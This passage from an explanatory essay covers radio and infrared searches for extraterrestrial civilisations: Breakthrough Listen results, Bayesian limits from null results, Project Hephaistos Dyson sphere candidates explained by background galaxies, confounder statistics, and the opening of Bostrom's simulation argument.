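The main objection is that humanity is suspiciously early only if we should think of ourselves as a random choice from all the civilisations that will ever exist. Many philosophers reject this reasoning. Humanity's apparent earliness also depends on planets around small, long-lived stars being good places for life, and some astronomers think that flares from those stars would strip away the planets' atmospheres. If either assumption fails, much of the need for a deadline disappears, along with the main evidence for the civilisations that impose it. The absence of visible aliens cannot replace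 that evidence, because Hanson and colleagues had already used it to choose the speed of expansion. For slower civilisations whose effects are hard to see, the model predicts that the sky should contain many large circular arcs at the edges of the regions they occupy.

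## Radio searches that found nothing

A civilisation that never left its own planetary system would be consistent with Hart's Fact A, because nobody from it would be here, but astronomers might still detect its radio transmissions. Breakthrough Listen, which began in 2015 with $100 million to spend over ten years, has done much of the recent searching. Its astronomers have observed thousands of nearby stars, the plane and centre of our galaxy, and 97 other galaxies. Supercluster's *What Has SETI's Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* acknowledges that they have not found aliens. How much that result matters depends on what they could have detected.

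### What a radio search looks for

Most searches look for signals that occupy a very narrow range of frequencies. The narrowest natural signals come from masers, clouds of gas that amplify microwaves as a laser amplifies light. Human transmitters can produce signals that are narrower by orders of magnitude, so a signal only a few hertz wide is almost certainly artificial. It is also easier to detect than a broad signal of the same power, because less noise comes in with it.

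People produce nearly all the artificial signals a telescope picks up. Motion helps distinguish these from signals sent from other planets. A transmitter on another planet accelerates relative to the telescope as both planets spin and orbit, so the frequency we receive slowly drifts. The Earth's rotation alone can shift a 1 gigahertz (GHz) signal by up to 0.11 hertz every second. A transmitter on the ground near the telescope moves with it, so its signal hardly drifts. Search software adds up the power along each of many possible drift rates and records a "hit" when the total stands out from the noise.

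Signals from satellites drift too, so astronomers also check the direction a signal comes from. With a single dish, they point at the star, then away from it, then back, and keep only signals that appear when the dish points at the star and disappear when it points away. The Allen Telescope Array in California, which uses 28 upgraded dishes, can form two beams at once, one on the target and one slightly to the side. A signal from the target should be at least 5.3 times (the square root of 28) stronger in the target beam, while most interference appears about equally in both.

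### A comet from another star

Astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS on 1 July 2025. It was the third object they had seen passing through the solar system from outside. It looked like a comet, and nothing suggested that anyone had built it. But our own Voyager probes will eventually drift past other stars, so it was reasonable to check for a transmitter. *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes a search with the Allen array that began about a day after the discovery was announced and collected 7.25 hours of data between 1 and 9 GHz.

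| Stage | Hits remaining |
|---|---|
| All narrowband hits | 73,974,799 |
| Without the frequencies most prone to interference | 11,175,586 |
| Without drift rates that did not suit the comet's motion | 1,933,782 |
| After a first comparison of the two beams | 775,840 |
| Plotted for a person to inspect | 211 |
| Worth following up | 0 |

Only 11 of the 211 hits had passed the test of being 5.3 times stronger in the target beam. The software added the other 200 because two sessions had produced no hits that passed. One of the 11 matched the frequency of the Iridium communications satellites, which can look like distant points in the sky. The filtering excluded about 16% of the band, so the team would have thrown out any real signal there along with the interference.

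A null result sets an upper limit on the power of any transmitter. Astronomers express this as the power a transmitter would need to produce the same signal if it radiated equally in all directions. The radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, once the most powerful transmitter on Earth, used about a million watts, but its dish focused the beam so tightly that it counts as 20 trillion. On the same scale, Sheikh and colleagues would have detected a transmitter of 10 to 110 watts on 3I/ATLAS, depending on its frequency and drift. They cite a search with MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa, that reached 0.17 watts, about the output of a mobile phone, over a narrower range of frequencies. In December 2025, Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues found no transmitter of 0.1 watts or more between 1 and 12 GHz (*Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*).

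These limits are so low because the comet was close, about 500 million kilometres away during the first search. They make it very unlikely that 3I/ATLAS was sending a steady narrowband signal towards us in those bands. They aren't evidence against a dead probe, and the Voyagers will be dead by the time they reach another star. The better reason to think 3I/ATLAS is not a probe is that it behaves like a comet.

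Astronomers also searched around K2-18b, the planet whose atmosphere prompted one of the 2025 announcements about possible life. In *Upper Limits on Radio Emission from the K2-18 System*, Wandia, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) used the Very Large Array (VLA) in New Mexico to look for natural radio emission. They detected none, which fits X-ray evidence that the star is quiet. Vidal and colleagues report that a search for artificial signals with the VLA and MeerKAT found no good candidates. The lack of artificial signals doesn't help determine whether microbes made the gases in the planet's atmosphere, because microbes wouldn't produce such signals.

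### Signals that pass the tests

The Parkes telescope in Australia recorded Breakthrough Listen's best-known candidate while pointing at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The signal was narrow, it drifted, and it was the first to pass every filter the programme then had. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reports that researchers found similar-looking signals when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human. The signal did not reappear in another 39 hours of observing Proxima Centauri.

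The Allen array's largest survey now has its own candidates. It covers the anti-solar point, which is directly opposite the Sun in the sky. Astronomers on a planet in that direction would see the Earth cross the Sun's face, and watching for such crossings is one of the main ways to discover planets. If they wanted to contact us, the crossing would be a natural time for their signal to arrive. Game theorists use the term "Schelling point" for a choice like this, which two parties can both reach without communicating. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026) note in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* that earlier radio surveys had covered the anti-solar point only by accident.

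The idea is sensible, but it assumes a good deal about the aliens. They have to want to contact us, choose this moment over others, and know our distance well enough to allow for the time the signal takes to arrive. The survey searches a strip of sky either way, but it has a much better chance of success than a random search if these assumptions are right.

In a 2023 pilot study, the team observed for 17 hours over three nights and recorded 1.9 million hits. They inspected about 2,100 plots by eye and found only noise and human radio interference. They would have detected a narrowband transmitter as strong as Arecibo's up to 44 light years away in the worst case and 124 in the best.

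The main survey has not yet produced a null result. In October 2026, *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) reported that the survey had covered about 12% of its planned positions. Software extracted nearly 170 million hits from the two-thirds of sessions analysed so far. Of the hits that people have inspected and classified, 25 are narrow, drifting and brighter in the target beam. Those 25 came from ten positions in the sky, with 14 from a single position in one session. The team has scheduled all ten positions for another look.

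The 25 signals are very probably interference. A filter that wrongly passed only one human signal in 7 million would let through about 24 from a collection this large. Repeat observations will help, but their timing matters because aliens might transmit only when the Earth crosses the Sun as seen from their position. That happens once a year for each position, so silence at any other time would be little evidence against them.

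### From null results to an upper limit

Finding no signal from one star tells us little about other stars, but many null results limit how common transmitters can be. Breakthrough Listen's first large survey, published in 2017, covered 692 nearby stars between 1.1 and 1.9 GHz and found nothing. In *Bayesian approach to SETI*, Grimaldi and Marcy (2018) take this to suggest that fewer than about 0.1% of stars within 160 light years have a transmitter that is at least as powerful as our planetary radars and whose signal reaches the Earth. We can work out how confident to be in that figure with a short calculation.

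1. Let *f* be the true fraction of stars with such a transmitter. A uniform prior treats every value of *f* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
2. If the search never misses a transmitter, the chance of finding nothing at one star is 1 − *f*. The chance of finding nothing at *N* stars is (1 − *f*)^*N*.
3. After *N* null results, the credence in each value of *f* is proportional to (1 − *f*)^*N*. The credence that *f* exceeds some value *x* is the area under this curve above *x*, divided by the whole area.
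4. The area above *x* is (1 − *x*)^(*N*+1) / (*N* + 1), and the whole area is 1 / (*N* + 1). The credence that *f* exceeds *x* is therefore (1 − *x*)^(*N*+1).

For 40 stars, this falls to 0.001 when *x* is about 0.155, so after 40 perfect null results we can be 99.9% confident that fewer than 15.5% of stars have a transmitter. For 692 stars, the limit is about 1%. The same formula gives only 50% confidence that the fraction is below 0.1%, so 0.1% is closer to a best guess than a firm limit.

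Breakthrough Listen's survey with MeerKAT covers far more stars. Its computers copy the array's data while other astronomers use the telescope, and form 64 narrow beams on stars in view. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech and colleagues, 2026) maps the coverage, which depends on where those other astronomers point the dishes. MacMahon and Czech put the total since mid-2022 at about 1.2 million usable observations, with some 29,000 new stars a month. If every observation were a perfect null result for a different star, the 99.9% limit would be about six stars in a million. At the present rate, the survey would need roughly another 90 years to finish its list of 32 million stars.

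Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, apply the same mathematics to future telescope searches for signs of life in planets' atmospheres. They try five priors and conclude that about 40 perfect null results would put the fraction of planets with life below 20%, at 99.9% confidence, and that about 80 would put it below 10%. A version of one proposed space telescope that could study only six suitable planets would leave the limit at 57%.

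They also find that, with 20 to 50 planets, the choice of prior makes relatively little difference. This is truer in percentage points than in proportion. Their optimistic prior, which counts the Earth as a success and Venus and Mars as failures, gives a limit of about 19% after 40 null results, while their most pessimistic prior gives about 3%. That difference is acceptable for planning a space telescope, but it matters more when asking whether one star in a billion has a transmitter, because 40 null results can't distinguish that rate from zero.

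Real searches miss some signals. When the detection probability *a* is below 1, the chance of finding nothing at a star rises from 1 − *f* to 1 − *af*, which weakens the limit on *f*.

| Detection probability *a* | 99.9% limit after 40 stars | After 692 stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 9.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 90% |

In the bottom row, 40 stars leave the limit where the uniform prior had put it before anyone looked.

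Angerhausen and colleagues use a harsher model in which a fixed share of the null results are wrong. If that share is 20%, the best estimate of how common life is can never fall below 20%, however many planets astronomers observe. Even a 5% share limits the estimate more than doubt about whether half the planets belonged in the sample, because observing twice as many planets would make up for that doubt. They present this as the most pessimistic assumption, and it is probably too pessimistic for radio searches. If transmitters are rare, most targets have none to detect, so nearly all the null results are correct even when the telescope misses half of the transmitters that exist.

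A more serious problem is that a search may miss every transmitter for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all civilisations transmit outside the band that astronomers are searching. After 40 null results, someone who started with a uniform prior over the fraction of stars with transmitters should be 98% confident that the band is wrong, and should still think there is an 82% chance that more than 15.5% of stars have transmitters. A uniform prior expects half of all stars to have one, so the wrong band is by far the most likely explanation for 40 failures. Someone who expected transmitters to be rare would have little reason to suspect the band. Searching more stars in the same band would not settle the disagreement, but searching other frequencies might.

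### How much of the search space anyone has covered

A search can get other things wrong besides frequency. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) tries to measure the whole search space for radio signals, which astronomers call the cosmic haystack. The paper's version has eight dimensions, including two for direction in the sky.

| Dimension | Range |
|---|---|
| Power | 10 trillion watts or more, about that of Arecibo's radar |
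| Distance | Up to about 33,000 light years |
| Direction | The whole sky |
| Frequency | 10 megahertz (MHz) to 115 GHz |
| Width of the signal | Up to 20 MHz |
| Repetition | From continuous to once a year |
| Polarisation | Any |

They left out a ninth dimension, the way a signal varies to carry information, because they had no good way to measure it. They then calculated how much of the haystack each major survey had covered, and the total was 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have searched about 8,000 litres, roughly the volume of a large hot tub. The survey of 692 stars accounts for about 500 of those litres.

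An earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues compared the search to a glass of water from the ocean. Such figures depend heavily on how the boundaries of the search are defined. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives the range behind Tarter's estimate as 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether a transmitter lasts for 100 years or 3 billion.

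If signals were scattered evenly through Wright and colleagues' haystack, there would need to be about 5 × 10¹⁷ of them for the searches up to 2018 to have had a 95% chance of finding one. But there is no reason to expect an even scatter. In *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI*, Houston, Siemion and Croft (2021) object that the calculation does not account for how likely a signal is in each part of the haystack, and that high frequencies make up most of the volume. The fraction searched is therefore not the detection probability *a*. If aliens prefer frequencies between 1 and 2 GHz, where astronomers have concentrated their searches, *a* could be far higher than the comparison with the oceans suggests. The comparison is still a good answer to people who think that astronomers have listened to the whole sky and heard nothing.

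The MeerKAT survey and most of Breakthrough Listen's other work came after this calculation. By the same measure, the full anti-solar survey will add between 7 and 41 litres. Even if searches since 2018 had multiplied the total by 1,000, it would be about 8 million litres, a little more than three Olympic swimming pools.

Weak limits are normal at the start of a search. Wright and colleagues recall a reviewer who complained about an early attempt to detect neutrinos, particles that stream out of the Sun. The reviewer compared it to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon, and concluding that it was more than eight feet away. Physicists later detected the neutrinos with better equipment.

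### What the silence excludes

The strongest conclusions are about powerful beacons that transmit all the time. If one nearby star in 100 had a beacon that the 692-star survey could detect, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 1,000, so the result is strong evidence against beacons being that common. If only one star in a million has such a beacon, the survey had a 0.07% chance of finding one, and finding none is almost no evidence against beacons that rare.

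The same survey could not rule out much weaker beacons, even in enormous numbers. Wright and colleagues calculate that a network of million-watt beacons, each transmitting in every direction, could be spaced about 0.9 light years apart without being excluded by the survey. That is much closer together than the stars in our part of the galaxy.

Distant transmitters are harder still to exclude. Grimaldi and Marcy calculate that if a future survey of the whole sky found no signals of Arecibo's strength within about 1,000 light years, there would still be more than a 10% chance, on fairly neutral priors, that over 100 such signals were crossing the Earth from farther away. To reasonably rule them out, a survey would have to reach about 40,000 light years, with receivers thousands of times more sensitive than those in use when Grimaldi and Marcy wrote.

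Timing also limits the conclusion. A transmission that lasts 100 years spreads through the galaxy as a shell 100 light years thick, and we can detect it only while the shell is passing over us. In Grimaldi and Marcy's model, if transmissions last 100 years on average, then for every one crossing the Earth now, about 870 were active at some point in the last 87,000 years, which is roughly how long a signal takes to reach us from the far edge of the galaxy. Hundreds of civilisations could have transmitted in that time without any of their signals passing over us today.

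The searches also could not have found a civilisation like ours unless it was aiming a powerful transmitter at us. Mobile phone networks produce the strongest signals that the Earth leaks in all directions, and Sheikh, Hort and colleagues point out that these signals are thousands of times weaker than our most powerful directed transmissions. The distance at which a telescope can detect a signal is proportional to the square root of the signal's power. A telescope that could detect Arecibo's radar from 124 light years away would therefore have to be within about 4 light years, slightly less than the distance to the nearest star, to detect these leaks, even if they were as narrow in frequency as a beacon.

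## Dyson sphere candidates and natural look-alikes

A civilisation whose radio leaks are too faint for our telescopes might still give off detectable heat if it used enough energy. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for civilisations that had surrounded their star with structures to collect its light. Astronomers call these structures Dyson spheres, although a swarm of separate collectors would be more practical than a solid shell.

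### Waste heat

Starlight that falls on a collector might run computers or light a city, but nearly all of its energy ends up as heat, which the structure must radiate into space to avoid getting ever hotter. A sphere as far from the Sun as the Earth is, absorbing all the Sun's light, would settle at about 120°C. It would glow most brightly at about 7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), in the mid-infrared, where the Sun is comparatively faint. A star with a partial sphere would therefore look a little too dim in visible light and much too bright in the mid-infrared.

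A civilisation that uses a lot of energy gives off heat even if it never chooses to send a radio signal. Vidal and colleagues add that traces of technology can outlast the civilisation that made them. An abandoned Dyson sphere would stay warm as long as it held together and its star shone on it.

The search for Dyson spheres assumes that some aliens use enormous amounts of energy. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, which is too little to detect from another star. A civilisation could also reduce its waste heat by beaming some energy away, for example to send messages or push spacecraft.

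### A hundred thousand galaxies

The G-HAT project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for civilisations that had captured much of a galaxy's starlight. Its astronomers modelled galaxies in which a civilisation absorbs some of the starlight and re-emits it as heat. They compared these models with data from NASA's WISE satellite, which mapped the sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres.

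In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported results for about 100,000 galaxies. None was bright enough in the mid-infrared for a civilisation to be turning more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight into heat, and only 50 were bright enough for the share to be above 50%.

Those 50 include Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies full of newly formed stars. Dust around the stars absorbs their light and radiates it as heat, as a Dyson sphere would. Dust is therefore a confounder, a natural cause of the same observation. The calculation used for radio surveys gives 99.9% confidence that fewer than about seven galaxies in 100,000 have a civilisation above the 85% threshold. A civilisation using a tenth of its galaxy's starlight would be hard to distinguish from ordinary dust.

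Wright, Mullan and colleagues had argued in 2014 that the search was worthwhile whether or not Hart was right about aliens filling the galaxy. If spacefaring life usually fills its galaxy, astronomers should look for it in other galaxies, and if it does not, searches within our own have better prospects than Hart thought. After the survey, Wright said that either the sample contained no galaxy-wide civilisations or they did not yet use enough energy for astronomers to recognise them. The survey could therefore have missed a species that had settled every star in its galaxy but used only a small fraction of the light.

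### Seven unusual stars

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for Dyson spheres around single stars. In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues screened about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. They combined WISE data with visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite and near-infrared measurements from the 2MASS survey.

Suazo and colleagues compared these measurements with models of stars partly enclosed by spheres at temperatures between about −170°C and 27°C. About 11,000 of some 320,000 infrared sources broadly fitted the models, according to *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (Kipping, 2026). The team then rejected stars that seemed young, since young stars often still have dust around them. They also used maps of infrared emission at 100 micrometres, and the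 positions of the sources at different wavelengths, to look for heat from something else. Seven candidates remained, labelled A to G.

All seven candidates are small, cool stars called M dwarfs. Any Dyson spheres around them would be absorbing about 7% to 17% of their light. Dust from colliding planets can also produce an infrared excess this large, but astronomers had seen such extreme dust discs around M dwarfs only where the star's spectrum also showed glowing hydrogen, a sign of youth. The spectra of some candidates showed no strong hydrogen glow. Colliding planets would therefore have been an unusual explanation, but still a much more likely one than aliens.

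The heat could also have come from galaxies far behind the stars. WISE's images are blurred over about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres, so a star and a galaxy close together in the sky look like one object. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) searched radio surveys and found sources near three of the seven stars, A, B and G. This suggested background galaxies, because M dwarfs seldom emit detectable radio waves, while galaxies with active black holes at their centres often do. Sharper radio images later showed that the source near G was an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

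It was probably a hot dust-obscured galaxy, or "hot DOG", in which thick dust hides a black hole that is swallowing matter. These galaxies are faint in visible light but bright at WISE's longer wavelengths, so one directly behind an M dwarf can make the star look as if it has a Dyson sphere.

### What the follow-up found

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared each star's position with the centre of the infrared light. For B and C, the light at 12 micrometres was centred a few arcseconds away from the star. Going by a sample of comparable M dwarfs, about half would show a shift as large as B's in WISE's data, and about a third would show one as large as C's. The stronger evidence of contamination is that a radio source lies at the shifted position for B and a faint galaxy at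 the one for C.

The same test found no clear sign of a background galaxy for D, E or F. But the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) had observed D and E in 2025, and its much sharper images show a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Project Hephaistos* that a Dyson sphere warm enough to explain the excess would be less than a tenth the size of the smallest detail JWST could make out, so it would have looked like part of the star. At 15 micrometres, D's star contributes only about 2% of the combined light and E's about 10%. The rest comes from the galaxies, whose spectra show that their light has been travelling for billions of years.

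| Candidate | Evidence | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Radio source about 1.3 arcseconds from the star | Background galaxy suspected |
| B | Infrared centre 2.7 arcseconds from the star and 0.5 from a radio source | Background source very likely |
| C | Infrared centre 3.8 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 from a faint galaxy | Background galaxy very likely |
| D | JWST images and spectrum | Explained by a galaxy, probably a hot DOG |
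| E | JWST images and spectrum | Explained by a dusty galaxy forming many stars |
| F | No contaminating object found in older images | Unexplained |
| G | Sharp radio images | Explained by an active galaxy |

The Hephaistos astronomers have since added three candidates, H, I and J. Ren and colleagues found marginal evidence of contamination for H and J and no obvious sign of it for I.

F is therefore the only one of the original seven candidates without a known or suspected background source. That is little reason to think it has a Dyson sphere, because D and E also appeared to have none before JWST observed them. The older images were unlikely to show a galaxy so close to the star, so the absence of one in the images of F is only weak evidence that none is there. A JWST image would be a much better test.

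### Underestimating coincidences

Suazo and colleagues had considered background galaxies and expected them to affect only a minority of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues, who include some of the same astronomers, later investigated what had gone wrong. Based on the estimated number of suitably bright galaxies in the sky, the chance that a given star has one within 3.25 arcseconds is about 1 in 80,000. In 2024, Suazo and colleagues applied this chance to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences.

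But WISE may have detected some of those stars at the longer wavelengths only because a background galaxy added its light. Leaving out the other stars therefore excluded most of the chances for such a coincidence. Applying the same figure to all 5 million stars gives about 60 coincidences.

Sixty is too high, because other filters would have removed many of these cases, for example by revealing the galaxy in visible light. Hot DOGs would pass those filters, but astronomers have not counted those faint enough to explain most of the candidates. Explaining all seven would require at least one Hot DOG per two square degrees of sky, and a survey of brighter ones found about one per 30. Zackrisson and colleagues think that looking one magnitude fainter, which is typical of the candidates, could plausibly raise the count tenfold. That would be about one per three square degrees, nearly enough to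 explain all seven.

Seven candidates from 5 million stars is a rate of 1.4 per million. In a search this large, a natural coincidence that is extremely unlikely for any one star can still be the best explanation for all the candidates.

### Aliens can explain anything

Sober's calculation for fossils assumed that nobody would mistake anything else for the trace. Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, work out what happens without that assumption. Let *a* be the detection probability, as before, and let *c* be the chance that a confounder produces a positive result whether or not the thing sought is there. They start with a uniform prior for how common the thing is. A positive result from one target then has a likelihood ratio of

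1 + (*a*/2) × (1/*c* − 1)

in favour of the thing existing somewhere among such targets. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.01, this is about 50. With *c* = 0.5 it is only 1.5, and with *c* = 1 it is 1, which means that the result is not evidence either way. The ratio after a null result is 1 − *a*/2, so a null result is not evidence either if *a* = 0.

Kipping and Wright argue that aliens in general cause both problems. Sufficiently advanced aliens could produce any observation, so if we count everything that aliens might explain as a positive, every target is positive and *c* = 1. Sufficiently elusive aliens could also avoid any search, which makes *a* = 0. The paper compares three rules for what to count as a positive:

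| Count an observation as a positive if | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Aliens could explain it | Everything counts |
| Neither nature nor life from Earth could explain it | Nobody knows everything that nature can do |
| No known natural process or life from Earth could explain it | The cause may be an undiscovered natural process |

They recommend the last rule, although a positive result then shows only that something new is happening. If we are certain that nothing known explains the observation, and *u* is the probability that an undiscovered natural process does, the odds in favour of aliens are (1 − *u*) to *u*. Those odds exceed 10 to 1 only if *u* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

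This is a useful check on people who claim to have found aliens because astronomers can't explain something. But 10 to 1 is only a convention. If *u* were 50%, the odds on aliens would be even, which would be the most important result in the history of the search and would justify a great deal of telescope time. *u* also depends on how common we think aliens are, so learning more physics is not the only way to lower it. Someone who thinks aliens are extremely rare will attribute nearly any anomaly to natural causes, usually correctly.

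The objection that aliens can explain anything applies to aliens in general. Kipping and Wright allow that it is weaker against a hypothesis about aliens that has well-defined limits. The claim that a partial sphere at about −90°C surrounds star D is specific enough to be proved wrong, because it implies that the extra heat comes from the star's position. JWST showed that the heat comes from elsewhere. Someone could reply that D's sphere gives off no heat, but that would only protect the claim from the evidence, as heatless fire does for Sagan's dragon.

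### When nobody knows how common the look-alikes are

In his 2026 paper, Kipping asks what a survey could show if we didn't know how common life or its confounders are. He focuses mainly on searches for gases produced by living things, but he intends the argument to cover technology too. One such gas, phosphine, shows why confounders are a concern. In 2020 researchers proposed it as a sign of life with "no known abiotic false positives on terrestrial planets", but by 2024 chemists had proposed at least three ways of making it without life.

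Kipping's model makes the favourable assumption that the instruments never miss a signature and never make errors of their own. A share *f* of the targets have a signature produced by life, and a confounder produces the same signature with probability *c* at each target. Both *f* and *c* have uniform priors. Kipping calls evidence strong if its likelihood ratio is at least 10.

If all *N* targets are negative, the calculation is short:

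1. A target is negative only if it has neither life nor a confounder, which has a probability of (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*).
2. If there is no life, the chance that all *N* targets are negative, averaged over every value of *c*, is 1/(*N* + 1).
3. If *f* could be anything, we also have to average over *f*, and the chance becomes 1/(*N* + 1)².
4. The likelihood ratio in favour of no life is therefore *N* + 1, so nine clean null results are strong evidence of absence.

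If all *N* targets are positive, the ratio in favour of life is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/(*N* + 1). This sum grows very slowly because a confounder present on nearly every planet would explain a long run of positives as well as life would. It is about 3.9 for 25 targets, roughly the number of planets that NASA's proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory might study, and reaches 10 only at 12,366 targets. Under two other priors that Kipping tries, reaching 10 takes 44 trillion and 67 trillion positives.

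The nine null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a uniform prior sets the expected share of planets with life at one half. Like the radio surveys, they are almost no evidence against the possibility that life exists but is very rare.

The figure of 12,366 positives also depends on allowing that *c* could be almost exactly 1. If we could be sure that *c* was no higher than 0.9, then 14 positives out of 14 would be enough. A ceiling of 0.99 would require 83, and a ceiling of 0.999 would require 461. Kipping objects that nobody could justify choosing one ceiling over another, and he may be right about the chemistry of unfamiliar planets. For Dyson spheres, the data justify a ceiling, because nearly all of the 5 million stars look ordinary and astronomers would have noticed a confounder that affected 90% of them.

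Kipping applies his formula to the 11,000 sources that fitted Suazo and colleagues' models and finds strong evidence that they are confounders, favouring confounders alone over a mixture of confounders and Dyson spheres by a factor of about 29. But the model treats *f* and *c* identically, so it would favour Dyson spheres alone over the mixture by the same factor. Confounders are the better explanation because we already know that dust and background galaxies exist, which the formula does not take into account.

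### Comparing two groups

Medical researchers deal with unknown confounders by using a control group. Astronomers cannot easily do the same, because they have no set of Earth-like planets known to be lifeless. Kipping proposes dividing the targets into two groups, with confounders equally common in both but life more common in one. If one group then has many more positives than the other, confounders alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

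If 24 targets are split equally into two groups, each group can have between 0 and 12 positives, so there are 169 possible results. Forty of them, or 24%, would be strong evidence for life. A clear result usually needs a difference of at least seven positives between the groups. With 76 targets or more, at least half of the possible results would be strong evidence for life. Some results are much more likely than others, so these shares are not the chance of success. If life is rare in both groups, the results that would reveal it are unlikely.

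The method fails if life is equally common in both groups, because the division then adds no information. It can also mislead if confounders are more common in one group. Both problems are hard to avoid at once, since any difference between planets that affects life is likely to affect their chemistry too. Kipping tentatively suggests comparing planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone, the region where liquid water could exist, with planets that share it with another Earth-sized planet. Life might spread between neighbours, and there is no obvious reason for confounders to differ between the two groups. He points out that astronomers may not find enough such systems and could easily overlook a neighbouring planet.

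Dyson sphere searches may be better suited to this approach, at least for background galaxies. The chance that a galaxy lies behind a star does not depend on whether anyone lives near that star. Astronomers could shift the list of star positions slightly across the infrared map, add the stars' expected light at the new positions, and run the same search again. Any candidates they found would be coincidences and would serve as a true control group. This would not control for dust around the stars themselves, because the dust would not be at the new positions.

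### Pulses that spell out pi

Some signals may have no natural look-alike. Kipping's example is a laser whose pulses encode pi to 100 places in binary. Pulsars emit very regular pulses, but no known natural process transmits the digits of pi. A source that produced decimal digits at random would match the first 100 only once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average. An undiscovered natural process might transmit the digits of pi, but that deserves a probability far below the 9.1% limit.

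Narrow radio signals are a less certain case. Kipping cites a 2024 proposal that cold clouds of hydrogen could produce them near 1,420 MHz, where hydrogen naturally emits. This might explain the "Wow!" signal, a strong burst that a telescope in Ohio recorded in 1977. Even if the proposal is right, it would not explain narrow signals at unrelated frequencies.

The main advantage of looking for waste heat is that it doesn't depend on a civilisation wanting attention. A search for messages containing the digits of pi loses that advantage, because only somebody who wanted attention would transmit them. The remaining alternative to aliens would be a human source. Kipping and Wright count life from Earth among the ordinary explanations, and a hoaxer might well choose pi. Before announcing aliens, astronomers would need to confirm with widely separated telescopes that the pulses came from beyond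 the solar system.

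## Bostrom's simulation argument

Astronomers looking for Dyson spheres know what kind of heat they should find. People inside a good enough simulation might have no trace to look for, in which case their credence that they are in one would stay at its prior. In 2003, Bostrom tried to work out what that prior should be by comparing how many people live inside simulations with how many live outside them.

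### Three alternatives

The argument concerns ancestor simulations, in which a civilisation recreates its own past in enough detail for the people in it to be conscious. Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has developed the powerful technologies that we can already see are physically possible, including the ability to run such simulations. According to Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, at least one of these claims is true:

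1. Humanity will very probably die out before it becomes posthuman.
2. A civilisation that does become posthuman is extremely unlikely to run many ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Only the third claim is the simulation hypothesis. Someone can accept the argument and reject that hypothesis, provided they accept one of the other two claims. Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and tends not to give a number, partly because one would suggest false precision. He remarks that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which of the three claims is true, but they pick different ones. He thinks there is no strong evidence for or against any of the three.

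The argument assumes that a computer could host a conscious mind and that posthuman computers would be powerful enough to simulate a great many people. Bostrom's 2003 paper estimated that simulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² per second. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If they lived for 50 years on average, they had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds of experience between them. Simulating all of it would take at most about 1.6 × 10³⁷ operations, which the planet-sized computer could perform in 16 millionths of a second. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, give a lower estimate of less than a millionth of the computer's power for one second.

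This counts only the brains. Bostrom argues that the simulators could leave out most of the rest of the universe and fill in details when somebody looked, as video games do. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that the simulation would need too much energy to be feasible.

### The share of people who are simulated

Let *f* be the share of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, *p* the share of posthuman civilisations that run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number of simulations run by those that do.

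1. Suppose that there are *C* civilisations, and that an average of *H* people live in each before it either dies out or becomes posthuman. Then *C* × *H* people live outside simulations.
2. The number of civilisations that run ancestor simulations is *C* × *f* × *p*, so there are *C* × *f* × *p* × *N* simulations.
3. Each simulation recreates a history with *H* people in it, so *C* × *f* × *p* × *N* × *H* people live inside simulations.
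4. Dividing this by the total number of people, inside and outside, cancels *C* and *H*. The share of people who are simulated is *fpN* / (*fpN* + 1).

If one civilisation in 100 becomes posthuman, one in 100 of those runs ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million, then *fpN* is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 100. The share is 100/101, or about 99%.

| Simulations per interested civilisation (*N*), with *f* = *p* = 0.01 | Share of people who are simulated |
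|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 1 trillion | 99.999999% |

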